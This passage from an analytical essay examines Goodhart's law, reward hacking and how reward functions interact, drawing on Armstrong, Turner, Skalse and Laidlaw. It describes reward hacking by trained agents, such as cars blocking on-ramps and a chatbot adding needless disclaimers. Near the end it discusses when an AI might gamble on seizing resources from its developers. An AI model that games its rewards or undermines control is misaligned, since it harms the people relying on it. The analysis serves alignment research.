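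Neighbouring corners come from policies that differ in just one state, and the agent can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising only in that state. Each return to the state starts a new cycle, and the cycles average out over a long run. A single agent can therefore achieve a mixture of the two corners' results, rather than gambling on one of two one-sided results.

A farmer who can choose a planting plan only once can't average the results over many coin flips. A single flip gives a full harvest of either apples or wheat, never half of each. The expected value of 5 is worth as much as a certain 5 only if returns don't diminish.

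### The strong case

In the weak case, R2 cannot fall below the default unless the optimiser spends money on making it worse. Suppose c = −0.2 and the optimiser has already spent 8 on R1. Each unit spent on R2 would now do harm, but if the optimiser spends nothing on it, V2 stays at 0. A strong negative interaction removes that protection. Suppose

$$V_1 = x_1 - k\,x_2, \qquad V_2 = x_2 - k\,x_1$$

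where k is positive and the optimiser may leave some of the 10 unspent. With k = 0.5, putting everything into R1 gives (10, −5), and V2 is negative although nobody did anything to R2 directly.

For both rewards to increase, x1 must exceed k·x2 and x2 must exceed k·x1. Combining these gives x1 > k²·x1, which is possible only if k is below 1. The sum of the gains is (1 − k)(x1 + x2), so the rewards are zero-sum in the game-theoretic sense at k = 1, and each unit spent lowers the total when k is above 1.

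| k | Everything on R1 | Even split of the whole budget | Choice of the mix at 50.1% for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (10, −5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (10, −5) |
| 1 | (10, −10) | (0, 0) | (10, −10) |
| 2 | (10, −20) | (−5, −5) | (0, 0), with nothing spent |

The last column follows from what a unit of spending adds to the mix. A unit spent on R1 adds p − k(1 − p), which is positive only if p exceeds k/(1 + k). At k = 2, the optimiser spends on R1 only if its confidence in R1 is above two-thirds, and likewise for R2, so it spends nothing when p is between one-third and two-thirds. At k = 1, the threshold is one-half, so the optimiser spends the whole budget for an expected gain of 0.02 and leaves R2 at −10.

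Being allowed to leave money unspent matters only when k is above 1. At k = 2, an optimiser forced to spend everything would make the gains sum to −10 however it divided the money. A larger budget wouldn't help, since an even split of 100 would give each reward −50.

Given these numbers, it seems better to reserve the word "antagonistic" for k of 1 or more. Armstrong's hostile squares are strongly negative, but their k is only about 0.07 (0.1 divided by 1.5), which is low enough for both rewards to gain. For flourishing lives and negative utilitarianism, whether the word applies depends on how much suffering each new life brings and how much suffering the same resources could relieve.

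In these linear examples, the frontier is equally flat with no interaction and at k = 0.5, so they don't fit Armstrong's claim that flat frontiers are more common when rewards are antagonistic than when they are independent and compete for limited resources. The frontier is longer at k = 0.5, running from (10, −5) to (−5, 10), so a small error in belief near 50% lowers the losing reward by 15 instead of 10. Armstrong's contrast would appear only if the independent rewards had diminishing returns, which bend their frontier outward.

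### A fall in value and a fall in attainable value

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who studies why AI agents might seek power, made nearly the same distinction in another forum exchange. A reader of one of his papers had described three versions of Goodhart's law for a proxy X and a goal Y. From mildest to harshest, the versions are that optimising X breaks its correlation with Y, that it makes Y harder to optimise, and that it makes Y fall. The reader thought the paper supported the second version and asked whether the third was false.

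Turner first answered that if Y stands for human values, both the fall in Y and the added difficulty are real and come from an agent's drive to take power and resources away from people. Otherwise, he said, one might expect only "evil" objectives to lead to catastrophe. The reader then clarified that the question was whether Y falls relative to a world where nobody optimises X or Y, which is also Armstrong's default.

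The reader used symmetry to argue that optimising one quantity need not lower another. Let X be the number of paperclips and Y an arbitrary quantity that nobody optimises, such as the ratio of bicycles on the Moon to flying horses. If optimising X tended to lower arbitrary quantities, it would have to lower both Y and 1 − Y, which is impossible because one rises when the other falls. So optimising X should be as likely to raise Y as to lower it. The number of happy people is different, because the world is already arranged to keep that number up, and a misaligned agent could disturb the arrangement. Turner accepted this and concluded that Y doesn't always fall, but that it should generally become harder for people to optimise. He described this as the difference between a decrease in utility and a decrease in attainable utility.

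If Y falls while nobody is working on it, there is a strong negative interaction. A fall in attainable value doesn't always indicate a weak negative interaction, because spending money on X also reduces what is attainable. Suppose the optimiser has spent 6 of its budget of 10 on R1. Before that, V2 was 0 and could have reached 10.

| Interaction | V2 if nobody spends anything on R2 | V2 if the remaining 4 go to R2 |
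|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Weak positive (c = 0.05) | 0 | 5.2 |
| Weak negative (c = −0.05) | 0 | 2.8 |
| Strong negative (k = 0.5) | −3 | 1 |

Attainable value falls in every row, even where R1 makes R2 easier to raise. In the weak negative row it falls by 7.2. The smaller budget accounts for 6 of this and the interaction for 1.2. Turner's explanation, that agents take resources from people, mostly concerns the loss from the smaller budget.

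The example of happy people also shows how a weak interaction can look like a strong one. If the optimiser already spends 5 on R2 and c is −0.05, then spending another 5 on R1 lowers V2 from 5 to 3.75, even though the effort spent on R2 hasn't changed. V2 is still 3.75 above the default of no effort, but 1.25 below where it was before the spending on R1. Most things people value already have a great deal of effort behind them, so in practice weak negative interactions may harm them more than the word "weak" suggests.

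### When maximising a proxy does worse than a default

Armstrong put the harshest version of Goodhart's law into an inequality in *All I know is Goodhart*. Let R1 be the proxy and R2 the true goal, and write V1(π) and V2(π) for the values of a policy π under each. If π₀ is a default policy and π₁* is the policy that maximises the proxy, the inequality is

$$V_2(\pi_1^*) < V_2(\pi_0)$$

It is useful to look at the gap W = V2 − V1 between the true goal and the proxy. Substituting V1 + W for V2 and rearranging gives

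$$W(\pi_0) - W(\pi_1^*) > V_1(\pi_1^*) - V_1(\pi_0) = C$$

Since π₁* is the best policy under the proxy, C can't be negative. The true goal ends up below the default exactly when the gap W falls by more than the proxy rises. Armstrong's example is a factory meant to make nails, with the number of straight metal pieces as its proxy. Suppose it makes 1,000 pieces by default, including 900 nails, and 10,000 pieces when it maximizes the proxy, including only 50 nails. The proxy rises by 9,000, but W falls by 9,850, from −100 to −9,950, so the factory makes 850 fewer nails.

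Armstrong treats the inequality as information that an agent could use. An agent that knows R1 and thinks every gap W is as likely as its opposite, −W, will simply maximise R1, because the possible gaps cancel out. If the agent also knows that the inequality holds, the gaps no longer cancel, because −W fails the inequality whenever W satisfies it. The agent then has to take the possible gaps into account and will no longer simply maximise the proxy R1.

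A commenter objected that this rules out very little. The inequality concerns two policies, and the agent could look for a third that scores almost as well on the proxy and is just as bad for the true goal. Without knowing something about how W behaves across policies, we can't infer anything about that third policy from a low value at π₁*. Armstrong conceded that a single bit of information can't help much.

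The inequality also doesn't separate the kinds of interaction. Another commenter under the post imagined someone whose true goal is x + 2y but who pursues only x, because y has always been 10 and they haven't noticed that it matters. They start with x = 2, which gives a score of 22. Raising x to 10 improves the score to 30. But x and y share a pool of 20, so when x reaches 20, y is 0 and the score is 20, lower than at the start. The inequality holds if the starting state is the default, even though x doesn't affect how many resources a unit of y takes or how much that unit adds to the score. The loss comes entirely from moving resources out of y.

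There is a separate dispute about whether to expect such falls in general. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong points out that every goal that suffers from the pursuit of a proxy has a counterpart that benefits, equal to twice the proxy minus the goal. In the nail factory, this counterpart rises from 1,100 to 19,950, more than twice as fast as the proxy. He concludes that people who expect a fall must know something special about human values. In his more natural example, the goal is average welfare and the proxy is the welfare of the worst-off person. Raising that proxy without limit must eventually raise the average, since the average can't be lower than the welfare of the worst-off person.

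Several commenters thought the mirror image was a cheat, because its definition contains the proxy. They understood Goodhart's law to be about proxies that people choose only because the proxies have tracked the goal in the past. One argued that hard optimisation leads to unfamiliar conditions, where past correlation is no reason to expect future correlation, so the goal drifts back towards its average level. This fits the reader's point to Turner, since a drift to the average is bad for anything people have worked to keep high but has no predictable effect on bicycles on the Moon.

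### When two rewards disagree about any pair of policies

A stricter approach is to look for any disagreement at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there is some pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders. That is, for some policies π and π′,

$$V_1(\pi) < V_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad V_2(\pi) > V_2(\pi')$$

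If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and improving a policy according to one can never make it worse according to the other.

Their first example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic over cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. If the robot can also clean a room with some probability, this proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both rewards, while cleaning the attic with 90% probability and the kitchen for certain scores 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the owner's reward.

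Skalse and colleagues prove that once all stochastic policies are available, any two reward functions are hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. Their abstract mentions only the first exception.

The proof is simplest if the agent may toss a coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. Suppose R1 and R2 are unhackable and neither is constant. Skalse and colleagues take one policy that is best under both rewards and another that is worst under both. Choosing between these with a biased coin can give any expected value from worst to best, depending on the bias. So for any policy π, some bias α towards the best policy gives the same value as π under R1, and some bias β does the same under R2. If α and β differed, a coin with a bias halfway between them would give a higher value than π under one reward and a lower value under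 the other, which would make the pair hackable. So α and β are equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The theorem also covers agents that can only randomise afresh at each step, though the proof is harder. The proof uses the linear relationship between a policy's value and its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state (with later visits counting for less). Where policies can vary freely, one can adjust the visit counts slightly in any direction. Each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest, and unless these two directions coincide, some small adjustment raises one reward and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, since small adjustments are still possible.

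With finitely many policies, there may be no policy in the direction that would expose the disagreement between two reward functions. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function then has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this second theorem: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a linear function can only rise, fall or stay level, so two non-constant rewards must rank the policies either identically or in reverse. The correction excludes this degenerate case and leaves the main result unchanged.

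A proxy and a true reward can be a hackable pair even when they disagree only slightly. Suppose a robot chooses among three squares worth 0, 0.5 and 1 under the proxy and 0, 0.501 and 1 under the true reward. A lottery that gives the last square with a probability of 50.05% and the first square otherwise has an expected value of 0.5005 under both. That is more than the middle square is worth under the proxy but less than it is worth under the true reward, so the pair is hackable. Yet choosing the lottery over the middle square loses only 0.0005 of true reward, and a robot that maximises the proxy goes to the last square, which is also the best one under the true reward.

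Hackability doesn't distinguish weak from strong interaction either, or even positive from negative. Apples and honey make each other more productive, but they are hackable at c = 0.05 because the two rewards rank (10, 0) and (0, 10) in opposite orders. The definition doesn't include a default outcome, so it can't show whether either reward ends up lower than it would have been if nobody had optimized anything.

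Skalse and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true values differ by less than some threshold, or weighting each disagreement by how likely training is to encounter it. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The quoted conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, as the three squares show.

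### How far the true reward falls

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject the strict definition and define hacking relative to a default, which is a base policy such as a model of how people normally drive. A proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, which excludes proxies such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. This is Armstrong's inequality with the base policy in place of π₀.

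They optimised flawed proxies in five simulated environments and measured the true reward. One environment was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences. In it, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The scores below are medians over five runs.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Proxy optimised | True reward optimised |
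|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Counts average speed, not commuting time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose control (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin before health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Human feedback | Comes from a smaller reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

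The true reward fell below the base policy in all five, but by very different amounts. The scores are in different units, so one way to compare them is to divide each fall by the improvement from optimising the true reward directly. On that scale, the fall was about 1.3 for the tomatoes, 1.8 for the pandemic, 18 for blood glucose and 41 for traffic, where self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to keep motorway traffic fast. A yes-or-no test would put all of these in the same category as the three squares.

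The five environments are a poor guide to how often such falls occur, because three came from earlier work as known examples of reward hacking. An experiment by Pan and colleagues, cited by Skalse and colleagues, gives a better indication. Hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of its nine settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies on the same proxies with a penalty for departing from the base policy's behaviour. With the best-performing type and strength of penalty, the true reward rose above the base policy's in all five environments, reaching −1,150 in traffic control. An optimiser could therefore improve the true reward by following the proxy part of the way, and the damage came from pursuing the proxy without restraint. The two rewards were not antagonistic in these environments, whereas they would be if k were 1 or more.

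## Adding diminishing returns

Armstrong predicted that diminishing returns soften weak negative interactions but can't solve strong ones. He gave no argument for this, and he later retracted the comment in which he said it. The budget examples offer a way to test the prediction. So far, each extra unit of V1 or V2 has counted as much as the one before. Returns diminish if the optimiser instead maximises a weighted sum of the scores u(V1) and u(V2), where u rises more and more slowly as V increases.

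Armstrong illustrates the kind of curvature he means with two small changes to the world that cancel out, such as slightly more friendship and slightly less fun. If both changes were a million times larger, they would still cancel under linear rewards, but he expects that the world would typically be much worse than before.

### A weak interaction with square-root returns

Here u(V) = √V, so doubling a reward's score takes four times the value. Each reward has a weight of 1, and the optimiser spends the whole budget of 10.

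| c | Value of each reward in an even split | Total score of an even split | Total score with everything on one reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| −0.05 | 3.75 | 3.87 | 3.16 |
| −0.1 | 2.5 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| −0.15 | 1.25 | 2.24 | 3.16 |

At c = −0.05, the linear optimiser put everything on one reward. With square-root returns, it splits the budget evenly, and small errors in belief do little harm. When its confidence in R1 moves from 49.9% to 50.1%, V1 rises from 3.69 to 3.81, whereas with linear returns it jumped from 0 to 10. Larger differences in belief still have a big effect. At 60%, the optimiser puts about 8.6 into R1 and 1.4 into R2, instead of the 6.9 and 3.1 it would choose without the interaction.

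Diminishing returns also remove the advantage of tossing a coin for the whole budget. At c = −0.05, each reward's expected score is 1.58 with the coin toss, compared with 1.94 with an even split.

At c = −0.1, the interference exactly cancels the diminishing returns, so every division of the budget scores the same if the optimiser considers both reward functions equally likely. When it spends all 10, the factor 1 − 0.1·x2 equals 0.1·x1, so V1 is 0.1·x1² and its square root is proportional to x1. The frontier of scores is therefore a straight line again, and if the optimiser considers one reward function even slightly more likely, it spends the whole budget on that one. When c is below −0.1, spending the whole budget on one side is always best, even if both are equally likely.

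Armstrong was right about the weak case, provided that returns diminish fast enough to outweigh the interference. If each reward's score is its value V raised to a power a, the even split beats spending everything on one reward at c = −0.05 when a is below about 0.71, and at c = −0.1 when a is below 0.5. If the optimiser may leave money unspent, then for any negative c, funding both rewards is better when a is low enough. At c = −1, it can spend 0.5 on each reward and get a value of 0.25 from each, which beats a value of 10 from one reward if a is below about 0.19. As a approaches zero, any positive value scores close to 1, so the total score approaches the number of rewards with a positive value.

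### A strong interaction with returns that level off

Strong interactions can push a value below zero, where the square root is undefined. A score that works on both sides is

$$u(V) = 1 - e^{-V/5}$$

It is 0 when V is 0 and never exceeds 1. A gain of 5 scores 0.63, but a loss of 5 scores −1.72, because each additional unit of loss lowers the score by more than the last. The table gives both rewards equal weight and uses the earlier strong example, in which each unit spent on one reward takes k units of value from the other.

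| k | Total score with everything on R1 | Total score of an even split | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 0.79 | Even split, with values of (2.5, 2.5) |
| 1 | −5.52 | 0 | Nothing, or equal amounts on both |
| 1.5 | −18.22 | −1.30 | Nothing |

At k = 0.5, diminishing returns can bring both rewards above the default even though the interaction is strong, which Armstrong said they couldn't do. An optimiser with 50.1% confidence in R1 chose (10, −5) with the linear score, but chooses about (2.51, 2.49) with the new one. The improvement depends on the optimiser's beliefs. Above about 73% confidence in R1, it pushes R2 below zero again, and above about 95% it puts everything on R1.

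At k = 1 and k = 1.5, no choice increases both rewards, but diminishing returns can still limit the losses. At k = 1 and 50.1% confidence, for example, the linear optimiser leaves R2 at −10, while the optimiser with diminishing returns leaves it at about −0.01.

That protection comes from the shape of the score below zero. Suppose losses flatten out the same way as gains, so a gain of V scores √V and a loss of V scores −√V. At k = 1, the optimiser with 50.1% confidence then goes back to spending everything on R1, for an expected score of 0.006, and R2 is at −10 again. People who say that a reward has diminishing returns usually mean only the gains, which leaves open how an optimiser should score losses.

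### Why the sign of a gain doesn't change

If u is increasing and u(0) = 0, then u(V) is positive exactly when V is positive, so applying u neither creates nor removes outcomes in which both rewards gain. This explains the dividing line at k = 1 in the strong example, where both rewards can gain only when k is below 1. For those values of k, mutual gains are available even without diminishing returns, which only change whether the optimiser chooses them.

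Armstrong's claim is therefore correct when k is at least 1 and too strong when k is lower. His own hostile squares fall in the range where the claim is correct. The linear robot preferred one of them to an even split by only 0.16 on the weighted mix, so slightly diminishing returns on the totals would be enough to make it divide its time.

Randomising doesn't get around the limit at k = 1 either, because under diminishing returns a gamble's expected score is never higher than the score from getting its average outcome for certain. At k = 0.5, a coin toss between (10, −5) and (−5, 10) has an expected value of 2.5 for each reward, the same as the even split, but its expected score is −0.43 for each.

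The transformation can change the sign of the total reward if we apply it to each step's reward instead of to the total. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines a zero-preserving monotonic transformation of the reward for a single transition from one state to the next. This transformation keeps the order of all rewards and maps zero to zero, so each step's reward keeps its sign, but the total may not. Suppose a policy gives R2 a reward of 9 in one turn and −4 in each of the next two, for a total of +1. If we replace each turn's reward with the square root of its size and keep its sign, the total becomes 3 − 2 − 2 = −1.

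### Flatter gains or heavier losses

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that separates the two halves of the curve. The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward. They suspected that a plain sum lets a good score on one reward offset a terrible score on the other, and that it keeps rewarding improvements to a score that is already satisfactory.

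Their remedy borrows from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how satisfaction depends on consumption. A piece of bread is worth a great deal to a starving person and almost nothing to someone with an unlimited supply. They applied such a transformation only to the harmlessness reward. The transformed reward grew logarithmically above a threshold, and each unit of shortfall below the threshold counted double.

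A larger model then compared the answers with those of a baseline trained on the plain sum. In the table, a win rate of 0.5 means the two did equally well, with ties counted as half a win.

| Change to the harmlessness reward | Preference on harmlessness | Preference on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flatter above the threshold and steeper below | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Flatter above only | 0.57 | 0.27 |
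| Steeper below only | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The full transformation made the model more harmless without making it less helpful. The baseline had learned to earn reward with stock phrases. For example, when asked for hot dog toppings, it added that it was not a doctor. Diminishing returns alone did badly, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues attribute the fall in helpfulness to evasive answers. Adding diminishing returns to the heavier penalty for low rewards raised harmlessness by 4 points but lowered helpfulness by 7, so most of the benefit seems to come from the heavier penalty.

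These results are for one small model. The sign argument also works only if zero reward represents the default outcome, and nothing in this training procedure ensures that. A reward model trained on comparisons between pairs of answers learns only differences in reward, so its zero has no particular meaning. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose a threshold of 0 because it did best in a search over a few settings.

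### The robot that visits both squares

In Armstrong's own example of diminishing returns, the left/right robot earns less each time it returns to a square. Its nth turn there pays

$$\frac{1}{\log n + 1}$$

with the natural logarithm. The first turn pays 1, the tenth about 0.30 and the thousandth about 0.13. The example also has a discount factor γ below 1. Without it there would be no best policy, because the robot would want to spend infinitely many turns on the left and then infinitely many on the right.

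Armstrong states that for any γ, and any belief that gives both rewards some probability, the optimal policy visits both squares infinitely often. While the robot stays on the left, the payoff there shrinks towards zero, but the next payoff on the right doesn't change. A trip to the right therefore eventually becomes worth more than staying on the left forever, however unlikely the right reward is and however much the robot discounts the future. The robot later returns to the left for the same reason.

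Armstrong finds this behaviour "a lot less... Goodharty" than staying on one square. But "infinitely often" is a weak promise. If we ignore travel and discounting, a robot with confidence p in the left reward first tries the right square when p/(log n + 1) falls below 1 − p, which happens when n exceeds

$$e^{\,p/(1-p)\,-\,1}$$

| Confidence in the left reward | Turns on the left before the first turn on the right |
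|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 75% | 7 |
| 90% | 2,980 |
| 95% | About 66 million |
| 99% | About e^98, or 3.6 × 10^42 |

At one turn per second, the robot with 99% confidence would take far longer than the age of the universe to make its first visit, and travel would delay it further. Armstrong notes that the discount can also represent a probability of 1 − γ that the experiment ends on any given turn. If that probability is 1%, a robot with 90% confidence has about one chance in ten trillion of lasting long enough to see the right square, even though its policy includes infinitely many visits there.

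Even when the visits happen early, their share of the robot's time can shrink toward zero. At 60% confidence, the robot balances the two payoffs by keeping its turns on the left roughly proportional to its turns on the right raised to the power 1.5. When it has spent a million turns on the right, it will have spent about 1.6 billion on the left.

The problem is how quickly the reward shrinks. If the nth turn gave a reward of 1/√n, the robot with 99% confidence would try the right square after 9,801 turns. If it gave 1/n, the robot would try it after 99. All three rewards shrink towards zero, so all three support Armstrong's result about infinite visits, but they imply very different behaviour over any period that matters.

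### Uncertainty about the rate

Flo thought that predicting how returns diminish would be especially hard. A commenter under Armstrong's post made the same objection to his fourth condition, which requires the learning process to include diminishing returns explicitly. The commenter added that using the wrong rate could cause slightly milder versions of the same problems as ignoring diminishing returns.

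Much ordinary behaviour gives little information about how fast returns diminish. A person who prefers more of a single good to less would do so whether its value grew as V or as √V. Someone who divides a budget evenly between two equally important goods shows that returns diminish, but not how fast, since V^0.9 and V^0.1 both lead to an even split when the goods don't interact. Choices under risk are more informative. If someone is indifferent between a certain 2.5 units and an even chance of 10 or nothing, the square root is the only power of V that fits.

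Skalse and colleagues studied how to infer a reward function from data. They point out that several reward functions often fit equally well, even with infinite data, and that this is harmless if they all lead to the same decisions. With diminishing returns the decisions can differ, because two reward functions may agree over every amount anyone has ever consumed but differ when an optimiser produces a thousand times more.

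How people make mistakes also affects what their behaviour reveals. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers people who act "Boltzmann-rationally", meaning they usually choose the better action but choose the worse one more often when the difference is small. If we know exactly how noisy their choices are and how the world works, their behaviour determines the reward function except for two kinds of change. One adds bonuses that depend on the difference between successive states, and the other moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. Neither lets us change the shape of the reward curve in general, so under these assumptions mistakes help to reveal how quickly returns diminish. In practice nobody knows the noise level exactly, and an observer who gets it wrong will misjudge how much people care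 about each difference.

An optimiser that doesn't know the rate of diminishing returns can average over the candidate functions, but the commenter expected slowly diminishing ones to dominate the average. Suppose R2's score is certain to be √V2, while R1's score has a 99% chance of being √V1 and a 1% chance of being V1, which has no diminishing returns. The rewards don't interact and have equal weight. With a budget of 10, the optimiser gives R2 about 4.8. With a budget of a million, it gives R2 only about 2,270, or 0.2%, so a 1% chance that R1 is linear has almost the same effect as being certain of it. No budget would bring R2 above 2,500.

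Armstrong's one-line reply was to renormalise the candidates so that the slowly diminishing ones don't dominate. This works very well in the example, where scaling each candidate to run from 0 to 1 over the budget of a million raises R2's share from 0.2% to almost half.

Armstrong is right to want a deliberate normalisation, because the plain average already contains an arbitrary one. The linear candidate values a million units a thousand times more than the other candidate does only if the two agree about the value of the first unit, and that agreement depends on the unit chosen. If the same two formulas were applied to cents instead of dollars, they would agree about the first cent and disagree about the first dollar by a factor of ten. The thousandfold difference therefore isn't information that renormalising throws away.

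The deliberate one has drawbacks, though. Suppose the optimiser fixes the scale for a budget of a million and then has only 10 units to spend. Those 10 units score about 0.003 under the square-root candidate and 0.00001 under the linear one, so the linear candidate has almost no influence on small decisions. If the optimiser adjusts the scale to each budget instead, the weight of a unit depends on how many other units are available. A linear candidate's range also has no upper limit unless someone specifies the largest possible budget. The forum post *Gains from trade* describes a project at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that looked for a single correct way of weighting utility functions before adding them. Range normalisation had the most good properties, but the post calls it "a very silly one".

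### Quickly satisfied values and linear ones

When two rewards diminish at very different rates, both can score high on the same budget. Suppose R1 saturates quickly, with a score of 1 − exp(−x1/5), and R2 is linear, with a score equal to its share of the budget. With a budget of 100 and equal weights, the optimiser spends about 15 on R1. R1 then reaches 95% of its maximum score and R2 reaches 85%. If both rewards were linear and scored by their shares, their scores would add up to only 100%.

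Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies this reasoning to the long-term future. In its example, a large group has moral views close to common sense, and a small group is made up of total utilitarians. If the first group gets the Milky Way and the second gets all other reachable galaxies, each has a future close to the best it can imagine. The essay concludes that it could take a very small share of resources to give groups with easily satisfied views almost everything they want, and that people should aim to do so.

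A larger budget can make this easier, depending on how the rewards are scaled. Suppose R1 has a weight of only 1%. With a budget of 100, it gets nothing, because even the first unit adds more to the mix when it goes to R2. With a budget of 10,000, it gets about 15 units and again reaches 95% of its maximum. This happens only because R2's score is its share of the budget, so each unit adds less to that score as the budget grows. If a unit always added 0.01 to R2's score, R1 would get nothing from the larger budget either. The result again depends on normalisation as well as curvature.

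The resources left over go to whichever values have the most slowly diminishing returns. Forethought is unconvinced by the hopeful argument that these values will be altruistic because people soon have enough for themselves. Someone might want ever more copies of themselves, or more galaxies than a rival. Its essay estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. It adds that timing could change a bargain. People who value some goods with steeply diminishing returns and others linearly might be content today with the goods whose returns diminish. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods, and only their linear wants are left to bargain over.

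Forethought expects little gain from trade between two linear values. If the best use of resources is very specific under each value, a compromise is unlikely to beat letting each side use its own share. The exception is a "hybrid good" that serves both, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise, when one side values only bliss and the other values wisdom. Apparent similarity between values can make trade harder. For example, two people who care about worship but disagree about which god to worship may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

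Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* is more optimistic about linear values. In its example, each person values simulated copies of themselves a thousand times as much as an equal quantity of happy, flourishing people in general, and places almost no value on copies of anyone else. Neither good has diminishing returns. If a million people with equal resources all spend them on flourishing people in general, each gets a million times as much of that good as they could have produced alone. The outcome is a thousand times better for each of them than if everyone had spent their resources on copies of themselves. A single optimiser that gives everyone equal weight would choose the shared good whenever there are more than a thousand people. This strong positive interaction removes most of the conflict, even without diminishing returns.

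Diminishing returns limit how much value goods can add, but not how much bads can subtract. Forethought distinguishes views that combine goods and bads before applying the curve from views that score them separately. With the score used above, suppose R1 has nearly reached its maximum of 1 and something then does 5 units of harm. If goods and bads are combined first, another 5 units of good repair the damage completely. If they are scored separately, the harm counts for −1.72 and no amount of good can make up for it. It takes few resources to satisfy or ruin a value of the second sort, so a strong negative interaction remains dangerous to it even with a large budget.

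Once the quickly satisfied values in a mixture are met, any linear values in it still make more resources useful. *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this to argue against the hope that a powerful AI might take what it needs and leave people alone. People want only so much oxygen, but someone who also wants an ever better world can always use more resources. Similarly, an AI with many goals has a use for all remaining resources if even one goal is never fully satisfied. The argument is sound, but it concerns only the resources left after the other goals have been met. In the example with a budget of 10,000, R2's unlimited use for resources did not harm R1, because R1 had some weight in the mixture. A reward with no weight gains nothing from diminishing returns, even if an optimiser could satisfy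 it with few resources.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* bases a practical proposal on the same curve. If an AI wants something unintended that takes few resources to provide, such as a high score from a grader, the post suggests that developers should usually provide it as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. An AI that already has 99% of what it could want would need to be about 99% sure of success before gambling on seizing the rest, assuming that it trusts the developers to keep satisfying it and loses everything if it fails. An AI that values resources linearly and has 1% of what it could use would take the same gamble with a chance of success just above 1%.

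The proposal is weakest for an AI that has both ambitious motives and motives that take few resources to satisfy. The post's example is an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy in this way and 10% ambitious and misaligned. Once developers have satisfied the easy motives, the ambitious ones guide almost everything else the AI does, although it still has a strong reason not to get caught and lose what it has.

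## Finding the point at which a resource limit causes conflict

Flo feared that limited resources would make rewards interact negatively. In response, a commenter under Armstrong's post proposed a model in which raising any value takes some resource. Gaining access to more of that resource can be positive-sum, but spending it is negative-sum because whatever goes to one reward is unavailable for another. On this view, the economy can be positive-sum because it eases the shortage. The commenter wondered whether most interactions are positive-sum until they reach some resource limit, and negative-sum only after that.

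Armstrong replied that spending resources is generally zero-sum, not negative-sum, and the commenter agreed. The original intuition had confused spending with competition, in which rivals can waste resources on the contest itself. A single optimiser with two reward functions has no rival, so limited resources do not imply a negative-sum interaction between those functions.

"Zero-sum" describes the resource better than it describes the rewards. Moving a unit from R1 to R2 leaves the number of units the same but can change their total value, as with the farmer's hours. An optimiser that maximises a weighted mix of the rewards only makes moves that increase the mix, so unless it makes a mistake, the opportunity cost of a move can't exceed the gain when both are measured by the mix.

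That doesn't resolve Flo's worry. A later comment in the thread added that resource constraints would often make the best states for one reward bad for the other. We can start with two rewards that conflict only over a shared pool of resources, to see how much harm a shortage can do without the antagonistic preferences that Armstrong blamed.

### A pool of 10 units

Suppose the pool holds 10 units. R1 earns a point for each unit up to 4 and already has 4. R2 earns a point for every unit it gets.

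| Units for R2 | Units for R1 | Unused | Gains (R1, R2) from the current allocation | Gains (R1, R2) from no spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | (0, +3) | (+4, +3) |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | (0, +6) | (+4, +6) |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | (−1, +7) | (+3, +7) |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | (−4, +10) | (0, +10) |

R2 can take 6 units without R1 losing any points. From the seventh unit on, R1 loses a point for each point R2 gains. So the commenter's guess was nearly right, except that the interaction after the limit is zero-sum.

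Whether R1 "loses" anything depends on the default. If the default is the current allocation, moving resources away from R1 counts as a loss, and this happens from the seventh unit on. If the default is spending nothing on either reward, as in Armstrong's usage, R1 never loses, even when it ends up with nothing. This explains part of the disagreement, since Flo's worry makes most sense if we start from what R1 already has, and Armstrong's reply if we start from zero.

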